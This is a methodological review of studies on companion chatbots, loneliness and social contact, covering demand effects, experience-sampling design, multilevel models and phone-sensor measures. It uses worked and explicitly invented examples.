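If mood accounted for 15% of the variation in each of the three measures, with low mood raising reported chatbot use and lowering reported contact and wellbeing, then use and contact would correlate at −.15, and contact and wellbeing at .15. Both are close to what Zhang and colleagues found. But use and wellbeing would also correlate at −.15, nearly twice the −.08 in the study. To match all three figures, mood would have to explain about 30% of the variation in reported contact and only 7% of the variation in wellbeing. That seems unlikely, since mood should affect ratings of feelings more than estimates of hours. Mood may well exaggerate the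 path, but it doesn't easily explain all of it. Long-standing differences in sociability would fit the numbers better, and so would real displacement of contact by chatbot use.

The researchers also checked how much their result depended on measuring use and wellbeing in the same survey. They replaced follow-up use with simulated mixtures of baseline and follow-up use. The link between use and lower wellbeing remained but grew weaker as they gave baseline use more weight. Either shared-method bias or a real effect of recent use would produce this pattern.

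Folk and Dunn were better protected against the effect of passing moods because they compared AI use at one wave with isolation at the next. One bad evening could not affect both answers, although months of low mood could. Surveys that ask people to identify the cause themselves are more open to bias, because the answers partly reflect what people already believe about chatbots. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, surveyed 843 users once and relied on their own judgement of whether companion AI had displaced their offline social life.

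The best evidence for displacement comes from an experiment. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations and their reported in-person interactions rose by 0.18. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, so the results may not apply to people who use AI as a companion.

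The participants still reported on their own social lives, and they knew what they had given up. Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group. Yet among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage records, the groups did not differ significantly. The records cover only one service and vary too much to rule out a real difference, but people who took the longer break may have overstated how much they had cut down. Zhao and colleagues had no comparable records of the time participants spent with other people.

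## Companion-chatbot experiments and the problem of demand effects

Demand effects (answers that lean towards what researchers seem to expect) could also explain part of the evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found in several experiments that people felt less lonely just after talking to such a chatbot. Two other teams compared a chatbot with a different daily task over two or three weeks, and neither found that the chatbot reduced loneliness.

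### A week of chats, rated before and after

In their longest experiment, De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned just over 1,000 adults recruited online to three groups. One group talked for 15 minutes a day, for seven days, to "Jessie", a caring chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. They answered three UCLA loneliness items just before and after each chat. A control group answered the same items once a day and did nothing else. The third group never chatted, but saw a screenshot of the app and predicted how lonely they would feel before and after each of seven chats.

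Over the week, loneliness averaged 36.64 out of 100 before a chat and 30.74 after it, a small drop of about 0.20 standard deviations. The drop was largest on the first day and fairly steady after that. After chatting, people were a little over five points less lonely than the control group, although the difference was not statistically significant on three of the seven days.

Little of this relief seems to have lasted until the next day. If the control group was about five points lonelier than the chat group was after chatting, it must have averaged about 36, almost the same as the chat group before chatting. If the relief had built up over the week, the chat group would have started its later sessions less lonely than the control group. Loneliness fell in both groups during the week, by 0.92 points a day with the chatbot and 1.42 without it. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily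 check-ins may have felt caring, which would be a case of reactivity. They did not question participants after the seventh day.

More people also dropped out of the chat group (23%) than the control group (14%), probably because each chat session took about 20 minutes and the control group's survey took under two. People who found Jessie tedious may have been the most likely to drop out, which would make the chatbot look more effective than it was. But the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

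The 2024 working paper says that the chatbot "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), instead describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which fits the data better.

### Why asking twice invites a change

Suppose Ruth is in the chat group. She moves a slider to 45 to show how left out she feels, chats with Jessie, a kind chatbot, for 15 minutes, and then moves the same slider to 38. She remembers roughly where she first put it, and she may assume that nobody would repeat the question so soon unless the chat was supposed to change her answer.

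Ruth may be influenced by what she thinks the researchers expect even if she answers honestly. Loneliness can't be measured exactly, so if any score from 38 to 45 would be honest, she may choose one that fits the expected result. She might also want to help science, give the researchers something in return for her fee, or feel that her 15 minutes were worthwhile. Scores from before the chat can shift too, because someone who expects the chat to help may report more loneliness at first to leave room for improvement.

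On the first day of the week-long experiment, participants had to say whether the questions were about loneliness, joint pain or nutritional advice. The researchers excluded anyone who got this wrong, so all the remaining participants had identified the subject as loneliness. The group that only imagined the chats predicted an average drop in loneliness of 4.37 points, nearly three-quarters of the drop that real users reported. People who felt no different, but answered as they expected to feel, could therefore have produced most of the result. The predictions don't show that this happened, since people may expect a chat to help because chats do help.

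De Freitas and colleagues addressed part of the problem in two single-session experiments. In the first, 1,381 people rated their loneliness before and after talking for 15 minutes to Jessie, to an unemotional assistant, or to a limited chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and converting units. Loneliness fell by 8.73 points with Jessie and 2.10 with the assistant but rose by 0.51 with the limited chatbot, so asking people twice is not enough to produce a drop.

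In the second experiment, 713 people rated their loneliness only after the chat, so the results cannot come from people improving on an earlier answer. Those who had talked to Jessie averaged 25.62, against 36.91 for those with the limited chatbot, a gap of about 11 points, or 0.40 standard deviations. Expectations could still explain part of this gap, because people who had spent 15 minutes with a chatbot limited to grammar and sums had little reason to think it was meant to cheer them up.

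### Comparing the chatbot with another task

An active control is a comparison group with its own task. If both groups do a daily activity, fill in the same forms and get the same attention from researchers, any effects of those things should cancel out in the comparison between the groups. The control group in the week-long experiment filled in a daily form but had no daily activity.

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) used an active control with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen first-year student, others texted "Sam", a chatbot designed to behave like an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence a day about their day. All completed the UCLA scale before the trial and on day 15. Loneliness fell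 by about 9% in the group with a human partner and by about 2% in each of the other two, according to 404 Media. Only the drop in the human-partner group was statistically significant.

Without the journal group, the 2% might have looked like a small benefit of the chatbot. The comparison with human partners is harder to interpret because the groups differed in more than the messages they exchanged. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness than talking to an AI chatbot*, reports that the paired students met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which was not possible with Sam. The paired students had also gained a possible friend on campus.

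Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing *New York Times* word games, such as Wordle. The tasks were well matched, since both involved typing alone on a device, and both apps offered something new each day, rewarded regular use and advertised subscriptions. Of the 183 people who started, 155 finished, split almost evenly between the groups. Participants completed the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale four times, and the groups' scores did not differ significantly. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, but the difference was gone by day 21.

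An active control removes only the influences that the groups share, and their expectations may differ. Students might expect a companion chatbot to relieve their loneliness, but they probably don't expect that from writing one sentence a day. Guingrich and Graziano's control group may even have guessed that other participants had a different task, because the surveys included questions about whether word games could feel pain, hunger and love.

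Such expectations would normally make a chatbot look better than it is, so they probably don't explain a finding of no benefit. Li and colleagues had expected the chatbot to help about as much as a human partner. But expectations could have made the chatbot look worse if participants believed that a real person must be better company than a machine, or that the researchers were looking for harm.

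### Measuring how far people adjust their answers

Researchers can ask participants at the end of a study to guess its hypothesis, then check whether the effect appears only among those who guessed correctly. The results are hard to interpret because the effect can cause the guess: someone who felt much better after a chat may infer that the study was about feeling better. Participants can also know what researchers want without letting it affect their responses.

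Researchers can also create a demand effect on purpose and measure its size. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, did this for 11 standard tasks, mostly economic games, in online experiments with about 19,000 people. They gave some participants a weak signal, telling them that the researchers expected people with these instructions to do more of something, such as giving money away, than they normally would. Others were told that the researchers expected less. The two groups' behaviour differed by only 0.13 standard deviations on average. With a strong signal, which told people they would be doing the researchers a favour by doing more or less, the average difference was 0.6. The weak and strong signals had similar effects on what people believed the hypothesis was, so asking participants about the hypothesis would have missed most of the difference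 between the signals.

In a chatbot trial, the researchers would send both signals to both groups. Suppose that people rate their loneliness after a session, with these invented averages:

| | Told that researchers expect less loneliness | Told that researchers expect more loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 28 | 32 |
| Word games | 35 | 37 |

The smallest plausible benefit of the chatbot is 35 − 32 = 3 points, and the largest is 37 − 28 = 9. The true effect lies between them if people tend to go along with the signals rather than defy them, and if any hints in an ordinary trial are no stronger than the signals. The method takes little extra work, because researchers can repeat a question or two, with a signal attached, at the end of an existing study.

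The weak-signal figure gives a rough check on De Freitas and colleagues' results. If Ruth and others like her raised their first answers by 0.13 standard deviations and lowered their second by the same amount, loneliness would appear to drop by 0.26, more than the 0.20 found in the week-long experiment. In the experiment that asked about loneliness only afterwards, opposite shifts of 0.13 in the two groups would still leave 0.14 of the 0.40 difference unexplained, so that experiment is better evidence that the relief is real. However, demand effects as large as those from the strong signal could account for either result, and loneliness ratings may shift more than choices in an economic game.

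Cover stories hide the purpose of a study. In an earlier experiment, De Freitas and colleagues told some participants that they would be chatting with another person, when their partner was a chatbot. Loneliness fell by about 10 points among those who believed this, compared with about 7 among people who knew they were talking to AI. The believers cannot have been trying to make AI look good. But only 37% believed the story, which left 32 people to analyse, and they may have been more trusting or had better conversations than those who didn't believe it. The story also hid the chatbot but not the researchers' interest in loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano used no cover story, but their surveys mixed the loneliness items with questions on personality, self-esteem and attitudes to technology, which made the focus harder to spot. Their interviews probably revealed some of it, because they dwelt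 on participants' social lives.

Neither De Freitas and colleagues nor Guingrich and Graziano report asking participants to guess the hypothesis or deliberately signalling an expected answer to them. The accounts of Li's trial don't mention either method.

### Outcomes that are harder to adjust

What people do after payments and reminders stop is less prone to demand effects than their ratings on a slider. Li and colleagues left the chat rooms open for a week after their trial and recorded who returned. In an interview with Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li reported that 33% of those with a human partner came back, compared with 14% of those with the chatbot and 3% of those with the journal. About a third of the human pairs also exchanged contact details. Four weeks after their trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued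 their task. Of those who replied, 62% had kept playing the word games and 22% had kept using Replika, though these figures are self-reported.

These outcomes measure how much people liked an activity, not whether it made them less lonely. People can enjoy Wordle, for example, without becoming less lonely. When the partner is human, one keen student's messages can also draw the other back, which raises participation for both.

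The wording of a question also matters. Guingrich and Graziano asked the chatbot group how harmful or helpful Replika had been for their relationships with family and friends, and separately gave them an 18-item scale of social health that did not mention Replika. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were much more likely to call it helpful (r = .71 on day 21), but their social health scores were not correlated with how humanlike they found it. Perhaps Replika helped them in ways the scale missed, but it seems more likely that people who were fond of the chatbot rated it favorably.

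App-store reviews avoid demand effects because the reviewers don't know they will be studied. Using a classifier, De Freitas and colleagues found mentions of loneliness in 19.5% of Replika's reviews and 0.4% of ChatGPT's. About nine in ten of the Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness were positive. This helps to explain why people use Replika but is weak evidence of whether it works, because people who gave up on the app may never have written a review.

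### Asking to read the chats only at the end

Guingrich and Graziano also wanted the text of the Replika conversations. They waited until the final interview to ask for it, because people who know a researcher will read their messages may write differently, and they collected chats only from participants who agreed. A participant who expected to be read might not mention a break-up, or might describe it more cheerfully. That would distort the logs and could also weaken any effect of the chatbot, since the trial would then be testing guarded small talk.

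The delay probably achieved only part of this. Participants had to upload screenshots from the start and end of each day's session as proof, and Guingrich checked them all. The screenshots presumably showed a few lines of conversation. The researchers had also advised people not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying, which was sensible for security but discouraged the intimate talk that companion chatbots are for.

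Late consent has one ethical advantage over early consent. On day 1, Ruth would be agreeing to share conversations she hadn't yet had, whereas by day 21 she knows what she wrote and can refuse because of something she said on one particular evening.

The drawback is that she wrote it without knowing that anyone would ask for it. If she had known, she might not have mentioned her former partner, or might have declined to join, and giving permission later does not restore that choice. She also has to answer in a live interview with a researcher she has already met, who has been checking her work for three weeks, so she may feel awkward about refusing or worry that it will affect her payment. The people with the most private conversations are probably the most likely to refuse, so the remaining chats may make companion use look tamer than it is.

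Researchers could reduce these problems by telling people at the start that they will later receive an optional request for more data, without saying what it is. They could also confirm the full payment before asking, make the request outside the interview, and let people delete passages before sharing anything. A vague warning might make some participants slightly more careful, but that seems acceptable. Guingrich and Graziano's approach still left people more control than a trial in which researchers run the chatbot themselves. De Freitas and colleagues' software wrote running summaries of the information Jessie had gathered about each user, and Li and colleagues used a GPT model to rate the empathy in about 2,000 daily conversations.

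### Relief that fades before the next survey

A chatbot could make people feel better for a few hours without changing how lonely they are in general. Suppose each daily chat lowers loneliness by 5.9 points, as in the week-long experiment, and the relief halves every six hours. Only about 0.4 points remain when the next chat begins. The average reduction over the day is about 2 points, or roughly 0.07 standard deviations.

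Neither of the longer trials could have reliably detected so small a change. Li's trial had about 99 people in each group. If their scores were as stable as those in the MIT and OpenAI trial, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. Guingrich and Graziano had fewer people and compared the groups' scores without adjusting for where each person started, so their minimum was closer to 0.45. These trials are evidence against a large lasting benefit, but both could easily have missed a small one.

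The UCLA scale is also poorly suited to detecting short-lived relief because its scores are so stable. It can register change within two weeks, as it did for the students with human partners, but most of Li's participants were not very lonely at the start, so the chatbot had less loneliness to reduce.

In Li's trial, students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but their loneliness was no lower two weeks later. Li told Hepburn that the chatbot was like a "digital painkiller", which treats the symptom for a while. The comparison is reasonable, although negative mood is different from loneliness, and people can adjust their mood ratings to suit the researchers.

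Companion chatbots probably do relieve loneliness briefly, though less than the before-and-after scores suggest, and nobody has shown that the relief lasts. Feeling less alone for an hour still has some value if it doesn't replace a phone call that would have done more good. To find out how long the relief lasts, researchers would have to ask people how they feel at times unconnected with their chats, including the morning after.

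## A 14-day experience sampling study of role-play companions

For a week, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, asked 102 users of role-play companions, such as the characters on Character.AI, about their mood. They scored the participants' depression again after a week without the chats. Every mood question came at login or during a chat, so the ratings cover about ten minutes of each participant's day, although they call the method ecological momentary assessment.

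### One week on, one week off

The researchers recruited adults in Australia through Facebook and Reddit, and excluded anyone with a serious mental-health condition or in psychiatric treatment. They could not record conversations on Character.AI, so they built their own platform with 500 of that service's most popular characters, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

On day 0, participants filled in questionnaires on depression (the PHQ-8), loneliness (the ULS-8) and social anxiety. On days 1 to 7 they chatted with characters of their choice. Each day they picked an emoji to show their mood when they first logged in, after five minutes of chat, and after ten. On days 8 to 14 they stayed off the platform. They repeated the depression questionnaire on days 7 and 14 but apparently not the loneliness one, so the study can't show whether anyone became more or less lonely.

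The researchers kept 17,305 exchanges, about 24 per person per day. Each exchange was a user's message and the character's reply. The researchers used code numbers to link the exchanges to each person's depression, loneliness and anxiety scores. Some exchanges were sexual or touched on self-harm, so the record is much more sensitive than the mood ratings alone.

### Results for the four groups

An algorithm sorted participants into four groups by their loneliness, social anxiety and depression scores on day 0. The Healthy Group scored low on all three. The Anxiety-Dominant Group had high social anxiety, moderate loneliness and little depression. The Mild Distress Group had high loneliness and social anxiety with moderate depression, and the Comorbid Risk Group scored high on all three.

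The table gives Kendall's tau for each trend. Tau is positive if scores tended to rise over time and negative if they tended to fall. Asterisks mark trends significant at the 5% level.

| Group | People | Mood during a day's chat | Depression, day 0 to 7 | Depression, day 7 to 14 | Depression, day 0 to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 57 | +.143* | −.015 | +.041 | −.005 |
| Anxiety-Dominant | 12 | +.059 | +.051 | −.029 | +.076 |
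| Mild Distress | 10 | +.278* | −.432* | +.174 | −.342* |
| Comorbid Risk | 23 | +.087* | −.213* | +.078 | −.340* |

Mood improved during chats in three of the groups, most clearly in the Mild Distress Group. Depression fell over the week of chats in the two groups that were more depressed at the start.

Deng and colleagues conclude that short-term relief can mask longer-term deterioration. Their main evidence is that depression rose in the Mild Distress Group after the chats stopped. They report the rise as significant (Z = 1.05, p = .040), but a Z of 1.05 gives a p-value of about .29. The error seems to be in the p-value, since a tau of .174 for two sets of ten scores also implies a Z of about 1.05. So the rise was not significant, and on day 14 both distressed groups were still less depressed than at the start. The PHQ-8 also normally covers the past two weeks. If it did here, the day-14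 answers reflect the week of chats as well as the week after it.

The other sign of harm is that mood in the Anxiety-Dominant Group fell from day 1 to day 6 (p = .024). But the researchers report tests for 41 overlapping stretches of the week across the four groups. Only 19 were long enough for the test to reach significance, so chance alone would produce about one significant result. Two stretches were significant, both in this group of 12 people, and they shared five days. The fall over the full seven days was not significant.

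The type of character may matter too. With mentors and supportive friends, mood rose in every group, by 0.25 to 0.75 points. With romantic characters, it rose by 0.82 points in the Anxiety-Dominant Group and fell by 0.12 in the Comorbid Risk Group, but neither change was significant. Participants chose their own characters, and someone who chooses a romantic partner may already be in a different state from someone who chooses a mentor.

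The researchers also ran the conversations through OpenAI's moderation classifier and checked the messages it flagged. Risky content, mostly violence and harassment, made up 24% of exchanges in the Healthy Group, 11% in the Mild Distress Group, 9% in the Comorbid Risk Group and 6% in the Anxiety-Dominant Group. Much of it may have been play, such as a chat with a superhero about rich people being "fat cats", which was given as an example of harassment. If a company had used the number of flagged messages to find vulnerable users, it would have prioritized the group with the fewest problems.

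### No missing answers

Deng and colleagues report 2,142 ratings, exactly the number that 102 people would produce by giving three ratings a day for seven days (102 × 3 × 7). They also report 306 depression scores, exactly three per person. Taken literally, these counts mean that no participant skipped a day, closed the app early or missed a questionnaire.

A complete set of ratings would be very unusual. In *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method* (Eisele, Vachon and colleagues, 2023), students who were sent several prompts a day for two weeks answered 81% of them. At that rate, about 400 of the 2,142 mood ratings would be missing. An emoji question that pops up in the middle of a chat is harder to ignore than an ordinary prompt, but participants still had to log in every day and chat for ten minutes. The researchers evidently expected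 some of them to miss a day, because they offered 30 Australian dollars instead of 40 to people who completed at least six days.

The 102 people may be only those who finished everything, or 2,142 may be the number of ratings the researchers planned to collect. Deng and colleagues do not report how many people started, how many dropped out or whether any missing answers were imputed.

Dropouts could make the chats look better than they were. Suppose 130 people had started, and mood rose by 0.4 points per session among the 102 who finished but fell by 0.3 among the 28 who left. The average for all 130 would be a rise of 0.25, but the researchers would report 0.4.

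### Prompts during chats and prompts at random times

Researchers can time their questions in several ways. *Event-contingent* prompts follow an event, such as a meal or a chat. *Signal-contingent* prompts arrive at times the researchers choose, usually at random within set windows. In a daily diary, participants report on the whole day once, usually in the evening. Some studies in *Ecological Momentary Assessment Studies of Binge Eating in Non-Clinical Populations*, a scoping review, combined six signal-contingent prompts a day with extra reports before and after each meal.

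Deng and colleagues used only event-contingent prompts. These suit questions about the chat itself, such as whether mood rises in the first ten minutes. However, one man interviewed before the study said he felt comforted while chatting, but realised afterwards that he would rather talk to the character than to people, and felt bad about it. The last emoji question of the day would have come too early to record that reaction.

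Event-contingent prompts also collect almost no information about a person's social life. Suppose Ruth chats with a character for ten minutes at six o'clock on two evenings. She meets friends for dinner after the first chat, but after the second she cancels a dinner and stays at home. Her three ratings could be identical on both days. A question about who is with her would not help, because it would cover only the moments when she was using the app, and she would probably be alone for most of them.

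Random prompts give every waking moment a chance of being sampled, so the answers form a fair sample of Ruth's day. *Momentary solitude and affective experiences* divided each day into five two-hour blocks and sent a prompt at a random time in each, asking people about their social situation and feelings. If Ruth answered 70 such prompts over two weeks and was with other people at 28 of them, she spent about 40% of her waking time in company, give or take 11 percentage points. If that share fell in weeks when she used the chatbot more, it would be evidence that the chatbot was displacing time with people.

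Random prompts have the opposite weakness, as they rarely catch a short chat. Ten minutes is about 1% of a 16-hour waking day, so on average fewer than one of Ruth's 70 prompts would arrive during her daily chat. The best schedule therefore uses both kinds. *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* describes an exercise study that did this. The researchers sent 626 adults in four European countries seven random prompts a day, plus extra ones when a Fitbit detected 20 minutes of sitting or five minutes of walking or running. The questions covered mood, place and company. In a chatbot study, the end of a chat could trigger the extra prompts.

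Even random prompts give a fair sample only if people answer them. In the European study, participants answered 63% of prompts overall. They were less likely to respond at weekends, and less likely to answer random prompts than those that followed an activity. People who ignore their phones at parties will look less sociable than they are. A chatbot user who has her phone in her hand all evening may answer more prompts on the evenings she spends alone, which would make chatbot use look more isolating than it is.

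### Separating a person's bad days from differences between people

The standard tool for estimating within-person effects is a multilevel model, a regression that takes account of which answers come from the same person. It uses each person's average and their daily distance from it as separate predictors:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β_W (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ) + β_B x̄ᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

- yᵢⱼ is the loneliness of person i on day j.
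- xᵢⱼ is the number of minutes person i chatted on day j, and x̄ᵢ is that person's average over all days.
- β₀ is the intercept, the loneliness the model predicts for someone who never chats.
- β_W is the within-person effect, the difference in loneliness that goes with each minute above the person's own average.
- β_B is the between-person effect, the difference in average loneliness between people whose average use differs by one minute.
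- uᵢ is how much lonelier person i is, in general, than the rest of the model predicts.
- eᵢⱼ is whatever is left over on that day.

Take two invented users, Ana and Ben, over three days each:

| | Minutes of chat | Loneliness (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 20, 30 | 4.8, 5.0, 5.2 |
| Ben | 50, 60, 70 | 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 |

Ana and Ben are each 0.2 points lonelier for every ten extra minutes of chatting, so β_W is 0.2 / 10 = 0.02. Ben averages 40 minutes more than Ana and is 2 points less lonely, so β_B is −2 / 40 = −0.05. With β₀ at 6, the model gives Ana's third day as 6 + 0.02 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 5.2. The model fits these numbers perfectly, so u and e are zero. Both people were lonelier on the days when they chatted more, but an ordinary regression on the same six days would give −0.04 per minute, which suggests that chatting goes with less loneliness.

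Researchers can also let β_W vary from person to person, and would need to if chats help some users and harm others. Adding loneliness at the previous prompt is also useful, and serves the same purpose as including earlier isolation in a cross-lagged model.

Deng and colleagues could not have done this kind of analysis for daily use, because they have no ratings from time away from the platform. Their own tests did not separate the two effects either. Judging by the published figures for depression, they seem to have treated each group's scores as one series, for example 20 separate scores for the ten people in the Mild Distress Group, without matching each person's earlier and later answers. A multilevel model with minutes since login (0, 5 or 10) as x would have made better use of the mood ratings.

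The model doesn't correct for poor measurement. Matthias, Adiasto and colleagues (2026), in *Parental Smartphone Use and Children's Emotional Well-Being in Everyday Family Life*, had 131 parents report each evening for ten days on their phone use around their child and on how the child was doing. On days when fathers reported more use than usual, they also saw more threat to the child's psychological needs, such as belonging and self-esteem. On days when mothers reported more use, they saw more negative feelings in the child. Neither link appeared when the researchers measured use with phone logs. The logs came only from Android users who agreed to share them, so the sample may have been too small to detect a weak link. Shared-method bias could also explain the difference, since it can create within-person links as easily as between-person ones.

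### Why people who chat at their loneliest tend to improve anyway

People often turn to a companion when they feel bad. Feelings that are unusually bad tend to move back towards normal by themselves, a pattern called regression to the mean. If nothing else happens, the expected later score is:

expected later score = usual score + r × (score now − usual score)

Here r is the correlation between a person's scores at the two times. Suppose Ruth's usual loneliness is 3 out of 10 and she opens the app when it reaches 7. If scores three hours apart correlate at .5, we would expect her to be at 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 three hours later. She would probably credit the chatbot for this two-point improvement, even if it had done nothing.

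Regression to the mean is smaller over short intervals. If scores ten minutes apart correlated at .9, as they might, Ruth's score would drop by only 0.4 points. It may therefore explain only part of the rise in mood that Deng and colleagues found during chats. Demand effects could also have influenced those mood ratings, as they could the before-and-after ratings in companion experiments.

Regression to the mean is a bigger problem for the depression results, because the researchers formed the groups partly from day-0 depression scores and then tracked those same scores. Some people in the high-scoring groups will have been having an unusually bad fortnight. Suppose all participants averaged 6 on the PHQ-8 (range 0 to 24), one group averaged 14, and scores a week apart correlate at .8. That group's expected score on day 7 is 6 + 0.8 × (14 − 6) = 12.4, a fall of 1.6 points even if the chatbot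 had no effect. In the study, depression fell only in the two groups that had started with moderate or high scores, a pattern that either regression to the mean or a real benefit for distressed users could produce.

In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people an emotional-support chatbot for 14 days and invited them to check in whenever something happened. Participants rated their feelings before and after the chatbot's guidance in 1,093 sessions, about four per person per day. They felt more positive afterwards, and those who had been anxious felt calmer. The guidance may have helped, but people who check in because they are anxious will often be calmer a little later even without it.

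A comparison group would separate the two explanations if its members started out feeling equally bad. Each time someone logged in, the app could ask how lonely they felt, randomly either start the chat immediately or make them wait 15 minutes, and ask again after 15 minutes in both cases. If loneliness fell from 7 to 5.8 with the chat and from 7 to 6.4 with the wait, the chat would account for 0.6 points of the 1.2-point improvement. Some people would find the delay annoying, which could exaggerate the benefit of the chat. The app should never delay anyone who seems to be in crisis.

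### Does frequent questioning change the answers?

Eisele and colleagues tested for reactivity by randomly assigning 151 students to receive three, six or nine prompts a day for 14 days. Half the questionnaires had 30 questions and half had 60.

Over the two weeks, the students reported less positive feeling and less awareness of their emotions, but no change in negative feeling or rumination. They also answered faster, and their ratings varied less from one prompt to the next. They may have learned to use the scale more consistently or become bored. Few said the prompts had changed their behaviour. In interviews, some students said the study had made them more aware of their emotions, although the ratings showed less awareness.

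Eisele and colleagues found that students' mood fell no more with nine prompts a day than with three, which suggests that the questions didn't cause the drop. The study had no group without prompts, so approaching exams or something else in the students' lives could explain the decline. Whatever the cause, positive feeling fell over two weeks in a study unrelated to chatbots, so the Anxiety-Dominant Group's falling mood is weak evidence that companions cause harm.

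More prompts can burden participants without lowering response rates. Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021), in *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, sent 313 students either three or nine questionnaires a day for a week. The students who received nine found the study more of a burden but answered as large a share of the questionnaires. Five earlier experiments reviewed in the paper, one with up to 12 prompts a day, also found that frequency had no effect on response rates.

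Reviews comparing different studies are less consistent. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* pooled 23 studies and found an average response rate of 79%, with no robust difference by prompt frequency. But *Compliance With Mobile Ecological Momentary Assessment Protocols in Children and Adolescents* found that young people without a clinical condition answered 92% of prompts in studies that sent two or three a day, and about 75% in studies that sent more. Studies that send more prompts may also differ in other ways, such as how much they pay, so the experiments are better evidence about adults. For teenagers, who are heavy users of companion apps, sending only a few prompts a day would be safer.

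Long questionnaires may reduce data quality more. In a second experiment, Hasselhorn and colleagues gave 282 students either 33 or 82 questions three times a day. The longer version didn't lower the response rate, but it made students' mood ratings vary less and weakened the within-person link between mood and how outgoing they felt. A chatbot study with too many questions in each survey could therefore miss a real within-person effect even if everyone kept answering.

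### Daily diaries of AI use

The best daily evidence on AI and social contact comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose participants gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Participants completed longer surveys and 11 short daily reports on their mood, how many people they had interacted with, and how long they had spent socialising and working.

According to these reports, the two-week group interacted with 0.15 standard deviations more people each day, and the gap widened as the break went on. They did not spend significantly more time socialising on average, but that gap also grew. Working hours did not differ. The gradual change is more informative than a single final score because it fits the idea that people slowly return to asking others for help. About 8% of the two-week group wrote that they had turned to people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI.

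However, these reports are open to demand effects because participants knew what they had given up. Dropout also differed between the groups, with 26% of the one-day group missing the final survey compared with 14% of the two-week group. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, while the one-day group could earn less than $6. The daily surveys did not include a question about loneliness, so we can't tell from these reports whether people felt less lonely on the days when they saw more of others.

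The project *Psychological Effects of AI in Everyday Environments* at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development sends people questions in daily life about their use of generative AI, but one of its main topics is flow, or deep absorption in a task. No published study of AI use seems to have asked people at random times whether they were alone or with others.

Answering five half-minute prompts a day for two weeks would take each person about 35 minutes in total, roughly a third of the time that Deng and colleagues asked for. Three questions would be enough: how lonely people feel, who they are with, and whether they have talked to a chatbot since the last prompt. Researchers would not need to read any messages, but they would learn a good deal about when and with whom participants spend their time.

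## Predicting students' loneliness from phone sensors

Phone sensors keep recording when people ignore survey prompts, which they are most likely to do at parties. For *StudentSense*, researchers at the University of Melbourne collected phone data from 151 students over a 17-week semester. The data covered screen activity, app use, location, typing and on-screen text. The students also filled in questionnaires, including the ULS-8 loneliness scale.

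Loneliness, depression, anxiety and stress all fell after the exam periods. Students who used their screens more scored higher on one of the loneliness scale's eight items. This is weak evidence because the researchers had many phone measures to compare with each item. Students who spent more time at places that mattered to them, such as home or the university, were less depressed.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness*, tried to predict loneliness scores from phone data, apparently with the same 151 students. They describe their predictions as accurate, but guesses made without the phone data might have been about as accurate.

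### From raw signal to predicted score

Researchers first turn raw records into features, which are numbers that summarise behaviour over a set period. Doryab, Villalba and colleagues describe this step in detail in *Identifying Behavioral Phenotypes of Loneliness and Social Isolation with Passive Sensing* (2019). They collected 16 weeks of data from the phones and Fitbits of 160 first-year students at a university in Pennsylvania, and computed 77,805 features.

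To measure time at home, they took a location reading every ten minutes and calculated the student's speed since the last one. They treated anything above 1 km/h as travel and grouped the remaining readings into places. They defined home as the place where a student spent the most time between midnight and 6 a.m., and the feature was the time spent within 10 or 100 metres of it. Ruth's cancelled climbing evening would add several hours to this feature, as would an evening when her climbing friend came round for dinner.

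Every sensor has this problem:

| Signal | Example of a feature | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Hours at home | Friends come to visit |
| Bluetooth | Number of devices nearby | A crowded library |
| Calls | Number of calls with family | The family switches to WhatsApp |
| Screen | Hours unlocked | A long train journey |
| Keyboard | Average gap between key presses | A new phone |
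| Sound | Share of time with voices nearby | A television |

Researchers can combine sensors to narrow down what a student might be doing. Doryab and colleagues counted students as socialising if they spent at least 20 minutes in a residential building or green space and the microphone software detected voices or noise for at least 80% of that time. Under this rule, a student who talked aloud to a chatbot for half an hour while alone in her room would count as socialising.

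Call records are particularly hard to interpret. If Ruth's sister switches from phoning her to calling on WhatsApp, Ruth's weekly fifty minutes with family would disappear from the call log even though they still talk. A record of app use would show time in WhatsApp, but not whether Ruth was talking to her sister or reading a group chat. Researchers could ask people at the start which apps they use for calls, and ask again if the number of logged calls drops.

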